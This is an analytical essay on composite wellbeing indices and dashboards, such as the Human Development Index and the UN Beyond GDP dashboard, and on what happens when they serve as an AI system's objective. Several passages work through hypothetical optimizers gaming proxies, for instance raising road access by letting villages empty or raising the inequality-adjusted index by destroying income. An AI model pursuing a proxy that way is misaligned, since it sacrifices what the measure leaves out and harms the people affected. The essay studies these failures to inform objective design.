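# Composite wellbeing indices and indicator dashboards as specifications for AI objectives

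## Indices, dashboards and what it means to optimize them

A composite wellbeing index is a single number that describes how well the people of a country or region live. It combines several indicators, which are measured quantities such as life expectancy at birth. Statisticians convert the indicators to a common scale and take a weighted average. A dashboard presents a set of indicators side by side, with no rule for combining them. In both, the indicators represent dimensions, or domains of life, such as health, education and safety. National statistical offices and international organisations publish indices and dashboards so that governments and citizens can follow changes in living conditions that economic statistics miss.

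An index or a dashboard can also specify an AI system's objective. A system that divides up a budget or plans a city's transport needs a definition of a better result. A published wellbeing measure is an obvious candidate, since the data already exist and experts have debated its contents for years. But statisticians designed these measures to inform people, and a measure that does this well can still be a poor objective for an AI system.

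### Why statisticians went beyond GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. In 1934 Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026) recalls this warning. Governments still came to use GDP as a measure of progress. It has advantages in that role because countries compile it by common rules, most publish it every quarter, and a single figure is easy to compare across borders and years.

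Burger, Courchesne and colleagues (2026), in *Using Subjective Well-Being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards*, describe the main objections to GDP. It largely omits whatever has no market price, such as care within families, leisure and an unspoiled landscape. GDP per person is an average, so it doesn't show who receives the gains. People can also raise GDP by giving up things they value. For example, someone who works longer hours adds to GDP, but the time they lose with friends isn't counted.

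GDP can rise while health or biodiversity declines. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, reports that GDP in Northern America grew strongly between 2000 and 2020, yet median healthy life expectancy stalled in the early 2010s and began to fall before the COVID-19 pandemic. For Eastern Africa, it compares a rise in median GDP per person from $509 to $846 a year with a fall in an index of biodiversity intactness from 73% to 68%. Neither comparison proves that growth caused the damage, but both show declines that someone watching GDP alone would have missed.

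Some economists tried to improve on GDP while still measuring in money. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari (2026) cite William Nordhaus and James Tobin's Measure of Economic Welfare, and the later Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare by Herman Daly and John Cobb, which accounts for income distribution and the depletion of natural capital. Other researchers measured health, schooling or safety directly. This avoided having to put a price on them, but years of life and years of school can't simply be added together.

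### An index, a dashboard and an index with movable weights

The best-known composite is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income into one number per country. Statisticians normalise the three dimensions (put them on a common scale) and weight them equally. *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), traces the equal weights to the "Laplace principle" of using equal weights unless there is a reason for unequal ones. The equal weights are a convention and are not based on any finding about what people value.

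Dashboards tend to be large. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, count 59 indicators in 10 domains in the United Kingdom's Measures of National Well-being, 62 indicators in 12 domains in New Zealand's, and 234 indicators in the framework for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The entries can come from different surveys and years, and often describe different populations, such as children in one row and the labour force in the next. This means a dashboard can include nearly any statistic, but cannot show whether the same person is both in poor health and out of work.

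The OECD's Better Life Index falls between a composite index and a dashboard. It lets users weight its dimensions themselves, so someone who cares mostly about health gets a different ranking of countries from someone who cares mostly about income. The OECD cautions against using the index to track change over time. Burger and colleagues link this caution to differences in how much each dimension matters across countries and periods.

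### The dispute between the two forms

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to combine indicators into a single index. The UN Statistics Division's *UN NES Composite Indices* quotes Sharpe's 2004 description of two schools. "Aggregators" think that a summary number can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the media, and through them of policymakers. "Non-aggregators" would stop once they have a good set of indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

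The most influential text in the debate criticised both composite indices and dashboards. In 2009 the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance and Social Progress, led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, published what is usually called the Stiglitz-Sen-Fitoussi report. It urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from production to people's wellbeing and named eight dimensions of quality of life, including health, education, political voice and security. The report objected to composite indices because choosing their components and weights involves discretion, and Burger and colleagues credit it with making the case for dashboards as the more informative tool. But Alkire and colleagues note that the commission also complained of "large eclectic dashboards" because they give no overall view of whether things are getting better or worse. The OECD's *Twelve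 recommendations on the way ahead in measuring well-being* attributes the report's success to its ability to express worries that were already widespread.

Governments have since come to favor dashboards. Burger and colleagues report that more than 70% of OECD member states have built national frameworks on them, and that these frameworks tend to last longer than composite indices. But they argue that without weights or a headline indicator, officials can pick whichever indicators make them look good, and a dashboard can end up as a place to store data. They also criticize composites for hiding the difference between an educated poor person and an uneducated rich one, and for assuming that a gain in one dimension can make up for any loss in another. They propose putting people's reported life satisfaction at the top of the dashboard, with the conditions of a good life listed beneath it. They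 concede that life satisfaction could rise while the environment deteriorates for later generations, so they would keep indicators of sustainability and inclusion next to it.

In 2024, United Nations member states asked for "a limited number" of indicators to complement GDP. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the expert group behind *Counting What Counts*, co-chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. In May 2026 the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in four components. Nearly half of them come from the Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data.

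| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles (peace, human rights, respect for the planet) | 5 | Conflict-related deaths per 100,000 people; biodiversity intactness index |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Healthy life expectancy at birth; household disposable income per person; loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%; multidimensional poverty index |
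| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Net produced capital stock; share of people who say most people can be trusted |

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wrote that when one indicator improves and another deteriorates, a dashboard cannot clearly indicate whether a country is better off overall. It therefore recommended that statisticians develop a small number of headline indices to publish alongside GDP. Its members could not agree on one, and they printed two illustrative options that both start from household income and adjust it. Combining the dimensions is difficult partly because they come in different units, but the group also stressed that any rule for combining them involves value judgments. Even a measure that combines only income and inequality requires a decision about how much inequality a society should tolerate, and different decisions can produce very different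 results.

Outside experts are divided in the same way. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed thirteen publications that followed the group's report and found wide agreement that GDP is insufficient, but little on what should come next. Some commentators want a composite index because they think only a single number can compete with GDP. Others think combining poverty, inequality and everything else into one figure would defeat the purpose.

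Governments are now discussing how many headline numbers to use, if any, but have not agreed. Negotiators from member states began informal consultations in May 2026 and received a paper summarizing more than 160 submissions on 4 September. According to the United Nations (2026), some contributors wanted no headline number, others a few, and others a single composite index. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia resumed on 10 November, with a roadmap for negotiating a General Assembly resolution.

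### Reading a measure and optimizing it

All sides of this dispute assume that people will read the measures, and people know things that the measures leave out. Burger and colleagues give the example of household spending that rises because food has become more expensive. By this measure the standard of living has improved, but anyone who buys groceries knows it hasn't and discounts the figure.

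The designers of an optimizing system give it an objective, a quantity that they build or train it to maximize. The system then searches the actions available to it for the one that scores highest. If the objective is household spending, a policy that raises spending by driving up food prices can count as a success unless the designers write the objective to discount such increases. Household spending is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they actually want. The expert group observed that GDP also became a proxy when policymakers began using it to represent the wellbeing of a whole society.

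The gap between proxy and goal matters more when a system searches for ways to raise an indicator than when a person reads it, because the search covers options that the statisticians never considered. One of the expert group's 31 indicators is the proportion of the rural population living within two kilometres of an all-season road. This is a reasonable statistic on regional inequality, but a government that adopted it as an objective could raise it in several ways. Hypothetically, it could build roads to remote villages, move the villagers closer to existing roads, or let remote settlements decline until their inhabitants leave for the city. The last option raises the proportion by shrinking the rural population, without any new roads. A statistician who saw the figure jump would ask how it had happened, whereas a system that maximises the proportion alone would compare the three options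 only by how much each raises it.

Omissions from a dashboard also have a different effect when it becomes an AI system's objective. The expert group held that some human rights violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, cannot be meaningfully turned into metrics, and it asked governments to supplement the dashboard with qualitative monitoring and institutional safeguards. A human reader can follow that advice, but a system optimizing the dashboard gives zero weight to anything left out and will sacrifice any amount of it for a small gain in the score.

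Designers can limit the damage with a constraint, a condition that a solution must satisfy regardless of its effect on the objective. For instance, a ban on forced resettlement would rule out the second way to improve the road statistic, but not the third.

Writers on wellbeing statistics seldom discuss optimization, but one of Alkire and colleagues' eight criteria for a good measure is that it should not "compel the exhaustion of planetary resources when optimized for the current generation". They find that dashboards fail this criterion, because more of every indicator always counts as better and the implicit aim is for everyone to enjoy everything.

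### When dimensions conflict

Suppose a government is choosing between two policies using two indicators, healthy life expectancy and yearly household income per person. Policy A would bring them to 72 years and $21,000, and policy B to 70 years and $20,000. A *Pareto-dominates* B, which means that it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. Any index that rises with both indicators will rank A first, whatever its weights, and someone reading the dashboard will also prefer A.

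Now suppose the government revises policy B so that income reaches $24,000, with healthy life expectancy still at 70 years. A offers two more years of healthy life and B offers $3,000 more income, so neither dominates the other. The *Pareto front*, the set of available options that no other available option dominates, contained only A before the revision and now contains both.

Choosing between points on the front requires deciding how much income a year of healthy life is worth. If an index awards one point per $1,000 of income and one point per year of healthy life, A scores 93 and B scores 94, so a system that maximises the index picks B. With two points per year, the scores are 165 and 164, and the system picks A. The choice switches from B to A when the index values a year of healthy life above $1,500, but the published score doesn't show this threshold.

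A constraint, by contrast, rules out any option that violates it, however well that option does on other indicators. If healthy life expectancy must not fall below 71 years, B would be ruled out even if it raised income to $240,000.

A bare dashboard provides no rule for choosing between the policies. A minister can still ask who would lose the two years, look for a third policy or put the matter to a vote. But a program that must return one policy will do so even if its designers gave it no rule for such cases, and its choice will then depend on something accidental, such as the order of the options in a file.

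Conflicts like this one are routine for anyone who tracks 31 indicators at once. For each way of measuring wellbeing, we therefore need to ask which option a system optimizing it will choose when improving one dimension worsens another. For a composite index, that depends first on how much a gain in each dimension raises the index under its formula.

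## How the Human Development Index prices one dimension against another

The formula that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to combine the HDI's dimensions implies an exchange rate between years of life and dollars of income. A system that maximises the HDI would apply this rate whenever health and income conflict, even if no one had calculated it.

### From four indicators to one number

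UNDP builds the HDI from four indicators. Life expectancy at birth represents health. Gross national income (GNI) per person, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, represents the standard of living. Education has two indicators. *Expected years of schooling* is how long a child starting school today can expect to stay in education, and *mean years of schooling* is the average number of years that adults aged 25 and over have completed.

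UNDP puts these on a common scale by setting two goalposts for each indicator, a minimum that scores 0 and a maximum that scores 1. The *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the values and the reasons for them.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | UNDP's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country fell below 20 in the 20th century; 85 is a realistic aspiration |
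| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | Societies can subsist without formal education; 18 years usually means a master's degree |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 15 is the projected maximum for 2025 |
| GNI per person | $100 | $75,000 | Very poor economies have much production that official data miss; income above $75,000 should not raise the score |

An indicator's score is its distance from the minimum goalpost divided by the distance between the two goalposts. For income, UNDP first takes the natural logarithm of the income figure and both goalposts. It treats each dimension as a proxy for capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and assumes that each additional dollar expands these capabilities by less than the one before. With the logarithm, an increase from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much to the income score as one from $20,000 to $40,000.

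The education index is the ordinary average of the two schooling scores. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimension indices, which is the cube root of their product.

India provides a current example. IANS's *India's entry into high human development category* (2026) gives its figures for 2025 as a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and a GNI of $10,332 per person. With the goalposts above, the calculation runs:

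- Health: (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808
- Education: (13/18 + 7.3/15) / 2 = 0.604
- Income: ln(10,332/100) / ln(75,000/100) = 0.701
- HDI: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

UNDP's published value is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs probably explains the difference. The published value ranks India 127th of 193 countries, according to Business Standard's *India breaks into high human development league for the first time* (2026), between Iceland at 0.975 and South Sudan at 0.410.

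### Why UNDP changed the average in 2010

Before 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three dimension indices. A country with indices of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 scored 0.6, the same as a country with 0.6 in all three. Economists call this perfect substitutability, because a gain in one dimension always makes up for an equal loss in another, however low the other falls. UNDP adopted the geometric mean to relax that assumption. The uneven country now scores 0.545, and a country with zero in any dimension would score zero overall.

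The geometric mean still lets a high score in one dimension compensate substantially for lower scores in others. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei has an HDI of 0.837 and Costa Rica 0.833. People in Costa Rica live 5.5 years longer on average (80.8 years against 75.3) and can expect more schooling, but Brunei's income of $75,827 per person is more than three times as high. An AI system maximizing HDI would therefore choose Brunei's results over Costa Rica's.

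### The price of a year of life

The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one indicator that makes up for the loss of one unit of another. To find it for life expectancy (LE) and income, take the logarithm of the HDI:

ln HDI = ⅓ × [ln(LE − 20) + ln(education index) + ln(ln(GNI/100))] + a constant

One more year of life expectancy raises this by 1 / [3 × (LE − 20)]. One more dollar of income raises it by 1 / [3 × GNI × ln(GNI/100)]. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of dollars that count for as much as a year:

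**Price of one year = GNI × ln(GNI/100) / (LE − 20)**

This is an amount of yearly income per person across the whole population, not the value of one year of one person's life. The table applies the formula to three real countries and two hypothetical ones. For comparison, the last column uses the pre-2010 arithmetic mean with today's goalposts, under which a year of life expectancy is always worth about 10.2% of income.

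| Country | Life expectancy | GNI per person | Price of a year, geometric mean | Price of a year, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical poor country | 60 | $1,000 | $58 | $102 |
| Benin, 2023 | 60.8 | $3,806 | $339 | $388 |
| India, 2025 | 72.5 | $10,332 | $913 | $1,052 |
| Costa Rica, 2023 | 80.8 | $23,417 | $2,101 | $2,385 |
| Hypothetical rich country | 80 | $50,000 | $5,180 | $5,092 |

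The hypothetical rich country has 50 times the income of the poor one, but under the index a year of life there is worth 90 times as much.

An extra year of schooling counts for much more in the index than an extra year of life expectancy. For India, one more year on both schooling indicators counts for as much as $4,840 of income per person, or 47% of the national average. It would make up for a loss of 4.8 years of life expectancy.

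Small changes in the index can therefore come from very different events. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* finds that the global HDI rose by just 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years. India's HDI rose by the same amount. A rise of that size in India could come from about 12 more weeks of life expectancy or about $205 more income per person, and the index would not show which.

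### What a system would do with these prices

Suppose a system sets the hypothetical poor country's budget to maximise its HDI. A health programme would add one year to life expectancy and cost each person $80 of yearly income. The system would reject it, because in the index an extra year of life expectancy offsets a loss of only $58. In the rich country, the same system would accept a programme that cost each person $4,000 of yearly income for each year gained.

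Suppose the system works for an international donor and maximises the average of the two countries' HDIs. The countries have equal populations, and the education index is 0.4 in the poor country and 0.9 in the rich one. Giving $100 per person would raise the poor country's HDI by 0.0060 and the rich country's by 0.0001, so the system would send cash to the poor country. But if the donor had a medicine that would add one year of life expectancy in either country, the system would send it to the rich country, where people already live 20 years longer. The medicine would raise HDI by 0.0051 there and by 0.0036 in the poor country.

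This happens because the geometric mean multiplies the dimensions together. A gain in health raises the index more when education and income are high, and in this example that effect is larger than the boost the poor country gets from starting with lower health. Under the arithmetic mean, the medicine would add the same 0.0051 in both countries.

The donor could instead use UNDP's method for groups of countries, which averages each indicator across the population and then applies the HDI formula to the averages. A dollar then has the same effect wherever it goes, so the system would have no reason to prefer the poor country for cash either. Two reasonable readings of "raise human development in these countries" therefore lead to different allocations.

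The HDI gives no credit for income or life expectancy above their upper goalposts. Norway's income of $112,710 per person is $37,710 above the goalpost, so a system maximising Norway's HDI would give up all of that excess for one more day of life expectancy. In a country where life expectancy has passed 85, as it had in Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino in 2023, a further year adds nothing to the index.

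### Moving a goalpost

The maximum goalposts do not appear in the price formula. Raising the top of the life expectancy scale from 85 to 90 would lower the health index by the same proportion for every country below the caps, so the price of a year would stay the same. Under the arithmetic mean, the same change would cut the price from 10.2% of income to 9.5%.

The minimum goalposts do affect prices. If UNDP set the minimum life expectancy at 30 instead of 20, a year of life in the hypothetical poor country would be worth $77 instead of $58. If it set the minimum income at $500 instead of $100, the year would be worth $17, a fall of 70%. In the rich country, the higher income minimum would lower the price by 26%, to about $3,840. The price of a year of life approaches zero as income approaches the minimum.

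UNDP based these minimums on historical death rates and gaps in economic data. Those are sensible grounds for fixing the bottom of a scale, but they have no bearing on how much income a poor country should give up for a year of life. If the HDI became an objective, UNDP would still be setting that trade-off each time it revised a goalpost.

### Ravallion's criticism and the defence

Martin Ravallion, then director of the World Bank's Development Research Group, criticised the new formula as soon as it appeared. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he argued that it greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that most users would not realise this. He also objected that it valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

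The calculations above support both objections. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean cuts the price of a year of life by 43% in the hypothetical poor country and raises it slightly in the rich one. Labour economists commonly estimate that an extra year of schooling raises a person's earnings by around a tenth, far below the 47% of income implied for India. The second objection is weaker, though, because people value education for more than higher wages, and UNDP never meant the education index to measure earnings.

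Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, defended the new index in 2011. They argued that the HDI measures capabilities, and that a dollar adds far more to what a poor person can do than to what a rich person can do, so a year of life exchanges for fewer dollars in a poor country. On this view, a low dollar figure reflects how much a poor person can do with the money and does not mean that the person's life is worth less. Rodríguez went further and said it was "incorrect" to calculate money values from the index at all.

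In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that Rodríguez's position was inconsistent. Rodríguez agreed that the old HDI was deficient because its trade-offs were constant, but he had no grounds for that complaint if he thought trade-offs were irrelevant. Ravallion seems right, since UNDP changed the formula precisely to change how one dimension substitutes for another.

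The capabilities argument does explain most of the gap in the price of a year of life between rich and poor countries. The price differs 90-fold between the two hypothetical countries, and a factor of 50 comes from the logarithm of income, which represents the diminishing effect of money on capabilities. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from the geometric mean. Anyone defending that factor would have to argue that longer life matters less to people who are poor, or that balance across the dimensions is valuable in itself.

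The defence is much weaker when a system maximises the index. Someone reading a table of countries can decline to interpret the trade-offs, but an optimising system has to act on them. Preferring cash to an expensive health programme may be right in a poor country, where the money buys food and shelter. But the capabilities argument does not justify sending the medicine to the rich country. The health index rises by the same amount in both places, so the gain in health capability is equal by UNDP's own measure. The system favours the rich country only because its people are also better off in other ways.

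The HDI also influenced policy long before anyone considered it as an objective for AI. Ravallion pointed out in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) that UNDP documents many examples of this influence, including on policymakers in developing countries.

Ravallion proposed replacing the HDI formula with one developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traced the problems to particular axioms behind each method and showed how to build an index without those problems. The rankings may matter more for a published league table. But an AI system choosing between small budget changes depends mainly on the trade-offs, so a formula that serves UNDP's readers well could be the worse objective.

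### What the national average hides

All four HDI indicators are national averages, so the index does not reflect who receives a gain. *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (Bhagatkar, 2026) cites UNDP estimates that income per person in India is $5,290 for women and $15,069 for men. A policy that moved income from women to men would leave the country's HDI unchanged.

UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI (IHDI) lowers the index for each dimension according to how unequal people are in that dimension. It uses economist Anthony Atkinson's measure of inequality, which is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean. For two people with incomes of $5,000 and $20,000, the geometric mean is $10,000 and the arithmetic mean is $12,500, so the measure is 0.2 and the income index falls by 20%. In India the losses are 36.9% for education, 36.1% for income and 15.1% for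 life expectancy, and the overall score falls from 0.700 to 0.490.

As an objective, the IHDI rewards a system for directing gains to the people who have least, but it can also reward the system for destroying income, a serious flaw that the unadjusted HDI lacks. Suppose the richer person in the two-person example loses $5,000 and nobody receives it. Average income falls to $10,000, which lowers the unadjusted income index from 0.729 to 0.696. But incomes are now more equal, so the adjusted income index rises from 0.583 to 0.602. The IHDI therefore rises even though one person is worse off and nobody is better off.

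Giving the $5,000 to the poorer person would raise the adjusted index further, to 0.715, so a system that could transfer income freely would do that instead. If transfers were blocked or very costly, destroying income could still be its best option. At India's average income, the formula implies that destroying some of the income of anyone with more than about $13,200 a year would raise the index. The threshold is approximate because UNDP measures inequality with household surveys, whose definition of income differs from GNI.

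Like a dashboard, the IHDI misses overlapping disadvantages. UNDP calculates inequality separately for each dimension, so the score is the same whether one group is poor, unschooled and short-lived or three different groups each have one of these problems. A system maximising the IHDI would score no higher for preventing disadvantages from falling on the same people.

Another variant, the planetary pressures-adjusted HDI, multiplies the HDI by a factor that shrinks as carbon dioxide emissions and material use per person rise. UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025) reports that this lowers Iceland's score for 2023 from 0.972 to 0.735. The adjusted index gives a system maximising it a reason to cut emissions that the plain HDI does not. But UNDP counts emissions where production takes place, so a country could reduce its recorded emissions by closing its steelworks and importing steel. The adjustment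 also lets gains in the HDI offset environmental damage, without setting a limit on that damage. If a policy raised the HDI by 2% and lowered the environmental factor by 1%, the system would adopt it, and would do so again whenever the same trade-off was available.

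## How the averaging rule changes what gets optimized

In 2010, UNDP replaced the HDI's arithmetic mean with a geometric mean. Both are generalised means, a family of averages in which a single parameter, p, determines how far a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another. Two indices with the same indicators, goalposts and weights can therefore lead an optimizing system to very different choices if they use different values of p.

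### The generalised mean

For dimensions with normalised scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the generalised mean is:

**Mₚ = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)**

The power mean is calculated by raising each score to the power p, taking the weighted average, and raising the result to the power 1/p. With p = 1, it is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

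The marginal rate of substitution follows from this formula. For small changes, the education needed to make up for each unit of health lost is:

**(weight of health / weight of education) × (education score / health score)^(1 − p)**

When p = 1, the exponent is zero, so the rate depends only on the weights. When p is below 1, the rate rises as health falls further behind education. The table gives the rate under equal weights for a country that scores 0.2 in health and 0.8 in education.

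| Rule | p | Elasticity of substitution | Education needed per unit of health lost | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | Infinite | 1 | Full |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 4 | Partial |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 16 | Partial |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | No amount is enough | None |

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), measures how readily one dimension replaces another. If the resources needed to improve health rise by 1% relative to those needed to improve education, a maximising system lowers the ratio of health to education by 1/(1 − p)%.

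The last column uses the working definitions from *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026). Compensation is full if a surplus can offset any deficit at a fixed rate, partial if each further unit of deficit takes a larger surplus to offset, and absent if no surplus can raise the index above the level the weakest indicator allows. These labels describe how a rule treats scores after normalisation. The HDI, for example, takes the logarithm of income before averaging, so its trade-off rate in dollars differs from its trade-off rate in scores.

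### One budget, three domains

A hypothetical government must divide a budget of 1 among health, education and safety. Spending buys outcomes at a constant rate of 3 units per unit of money in health, 2 in education and 1 in safety. The three domains have equal weights.

Under the arithmetic mean, a unit of money adds 1 to the index if it goes to health, 0.67 if it goes to education and 0.33 if it goes to safety. These figures never change, so a system maximising the arithmetic mean spends everything on health.

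A system that maximises the geometric mean of the three outcomes also maximises their product. If it spends *a* on health, *b* on education and *c* on safety, the product is 3*a* × 2*b* × *c*, or 6*abc*. The yields contribute only the constant 6, so they don't affect the best split. The product is largest when *a*, *b* and *c* are equal, so the system spends a third of the budget on each domain.

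When a system maximises the minimum, raising any outcome above the lowest one does not improve its score. It therefore moves money out of whichever domain is ahead until all three outcomes are equal. Reaching a level *t* costs *t*/3 in health, *t*/2 in education and *t* in safety. These costs add up to the whole budget when *t* is 6/11, or about 0.55.

| Rule | Money for health, education, safety | Outcomes | Total outcome |
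|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 1.50, 0.67, 0.17 | 2.33 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.25, 0.31, 0.44 | 0.76, 0.62, 0.44 | 1.81 |
| Minimum (p = −∞) | 0.18, 0.27, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 1.64 |

The elasticity of substitution explains the pattern. With equal weights, the ratio of two outcomes equals the ratio of their yields raised to the power of the elasticity. Health yields three times as much as safety, so the health outcome is 3 times as high as the safety outcome under the geometric mean, 9 times as high at p = 0.5 (where the elasticity is 2) and 1.7 times as high under the harmonic mean. A p just below 1 therefore gives the lower-yield outcome almost no protection. At p = 0.9, the elasticity is 10 and the system spends about 1/20,000 of its budget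 on safety.

Lower values of p protect the weakest domain but reduce the total, and the minimum can do this to an absurd degree. If a unit of money bought only 0.01 units of safety, a system maximising the minimum would spend 99% of the budget on safety and leave all three outcomes at about 0.01. A system maximising the geometric mean would spend a third of the budget on safety and keep health at 1 and education at 0.67.

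As with the HDI, moving an upper goalpost changes the trade-offs under the arithmetic mean but not under the geometric mean. Suppose statisticians lowered the upper goalpost for safety, so that a unit of money raised the safety score by 4 points instead of 1. A system maximising the arithmetic mean would move the entire budget from health to safety, although nothing in the country had changed.

Real budgets seldom produce such extreme results, because returns usually diminish and many indices cap their scores. If no outcome could count for more than 1, the system maximising the arithmetic mean would still fund the domains in order of how cheaply they can be improved, raising health to 1, then education to 1, and spending the remaining sixth of the budget on safety.

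### Why country rankings barely change

In a review that appeared in July 2026, Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested whether the rules, which lead to such different budgets, also rank countries differently. They began with seven conditions for an index of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing. They derived most of these from the premises that human needs can only partly replace one another and that manufactured goods cannot replace natural systems. They accept that someone who rejects these premises would want different conditions.

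| Condition | What it requires | Where statisticians can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Formative measurement | The indicators make up wellbeing and are not interchangeable signs of something hidden | Measurement |
| Distributional sensitivity | A transfer from a poorer to a richer person lowers the index | Measurement, normalisation |
| Cross-border spillovers | Damage abroad counts against the country that consumes or earns from the goods | Measurement |
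| Limited substitutability | The lower a score falls, the more the others must rise to make up for it | Averaging |
| Intertemporal equity | Using up natural, human, social or produced capital does not raise the index | Measurement, normalisation, averaging |
| Non-linear transformations | Gains count for less beyond a sufficient level | Normalisation |
| Upper and lower limits | Other indicators cannot make up for crossing a limit | Normalisation, averaging |

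No method that da Silva Vieira and colleagues reviewed met all seven criteria. The averaging rule affects only three of them, so changing p cannot fix an index whose indicators leave out inequality or the emissions from imported goods.

They then ran 17 methods on ten fictitious countries with five indicators: carbon dioxide emissions and material footprint per person, life expectancy, education and income. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the countries in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Thirteen of the 16 other methods had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with the arithmetic mean. Even using the minimum moved no country by more than two places.

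The three exceptions differed for reasons other than compensation. One compared countries in pairs and used unequal weights (0.75). Another gave each country the weights most favorable to it (0.56). The third derived its weights from how the indicators vary together (0.55). It gave the environmental indicators negative weights, so the country it ranked first had the worst emissions and material footprint of the ten.

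The data are invented and the sample is small, and the review warns against interpreting correlation differences smaller than about 0.1. It concludes that statisticians can use the simplest transparent rule where indicators mostly rise together and rankings are stable, which is sensible advice for a published table of countries.

### Balanced and polarised profiles

Another test in the review separates the rules much more sharply. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared a balanced profile, with 0.4 on all five indicators, and a polarised one, with 1 on both environmental indicators and 0 on life expectancy, education and income. Both have an arithmetic mean of 0.4. For each rule, they calculated the polarised profile's score as a share of the balanced profile's score.

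An optimizing system, however, only compares options and does not use that percentage. The relevant figure is therefore the balanced profile it would rank as equally good, which the last column of the table adds, calculated from the review's formulas.

| Rule | Share of score kept | Equally good balanced profile |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 100% | 0.40 on everything |
| Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index: subtracts a penalty for uneven scores | 62% | 0.25 |
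| Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator: allows less compensation at low scores | 46% | 0.18 |
| Average of the square roots of the scores | 63% | 0.16 |
| Geometric mean, harmonic mean, minimum | 0% | 0 |

The square-root rule ranks differently in the two columns. In practice it is stricter than the two indices above it, because a system maximising it would swap the polarised profile for a balanced one of just over 0.16. Yet it keeps the largest share of any rule that penalises imbalance. That percentage depends on the scale used. The review notes that the Mazziotta–Pareto figure changes from 62% to 90% on that index's original scale of 70 to 130.

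As in the HDI, a zero in any dimension makes the whole geometric mean zero. In the review's data, the country with the worst environment and the country with the worst social conditions both score zero and tie for last place, which hides how different their failures are. These zeros are partly an artefact of the review's normalisation, which scales each indicator between the worst and best country in the sample, so some country always scores zero. The HDI's fixed goalposts prevent this, since no country has a life expectancy near the 20-year minimum.

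A zero score is a bigger problem when a geometric mean is used as an objective than when it is reported in a table. If two dimensions are at zero, improving only one leaves the mean at zero, so a system that can only improve one at a time has no reason to start.

Some index designers avoid the problem by replacing zeros with a tiny number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores how efficiently organisations use the units of text that AI models process, uses a floor of 10⁻⁹ and describes the effect on other scores as negligible. But if two of three metrics are at 1 and the third is at that floor, the geometric mean is 0.001. Raising the third metric to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the index by ten, although the metric rises by less than a millionth of its range. A system maximising the index could therefore collect a large reward for an imperceptible improvement. *An Italian Gender Equality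 Index* (2025) instead uses a penalised arithmetic mean, which responds to low values but does not fall to zero when one of them is zero.

### From rankings to optima

Rules that rank existing countries almost identically can still have very different optima. The review did not test this, but it follows from the formula. All generalised means give the same score to a country whose dimensions are equal, so the rules can only disagree about unbalanced profiles. These are rare in real data because countries with high incomes also tend to have good schools and long lives. An optimizing system is not limited to existing profiles, so if a very unbalanced one scores highest, the system will search for a way to reach it.

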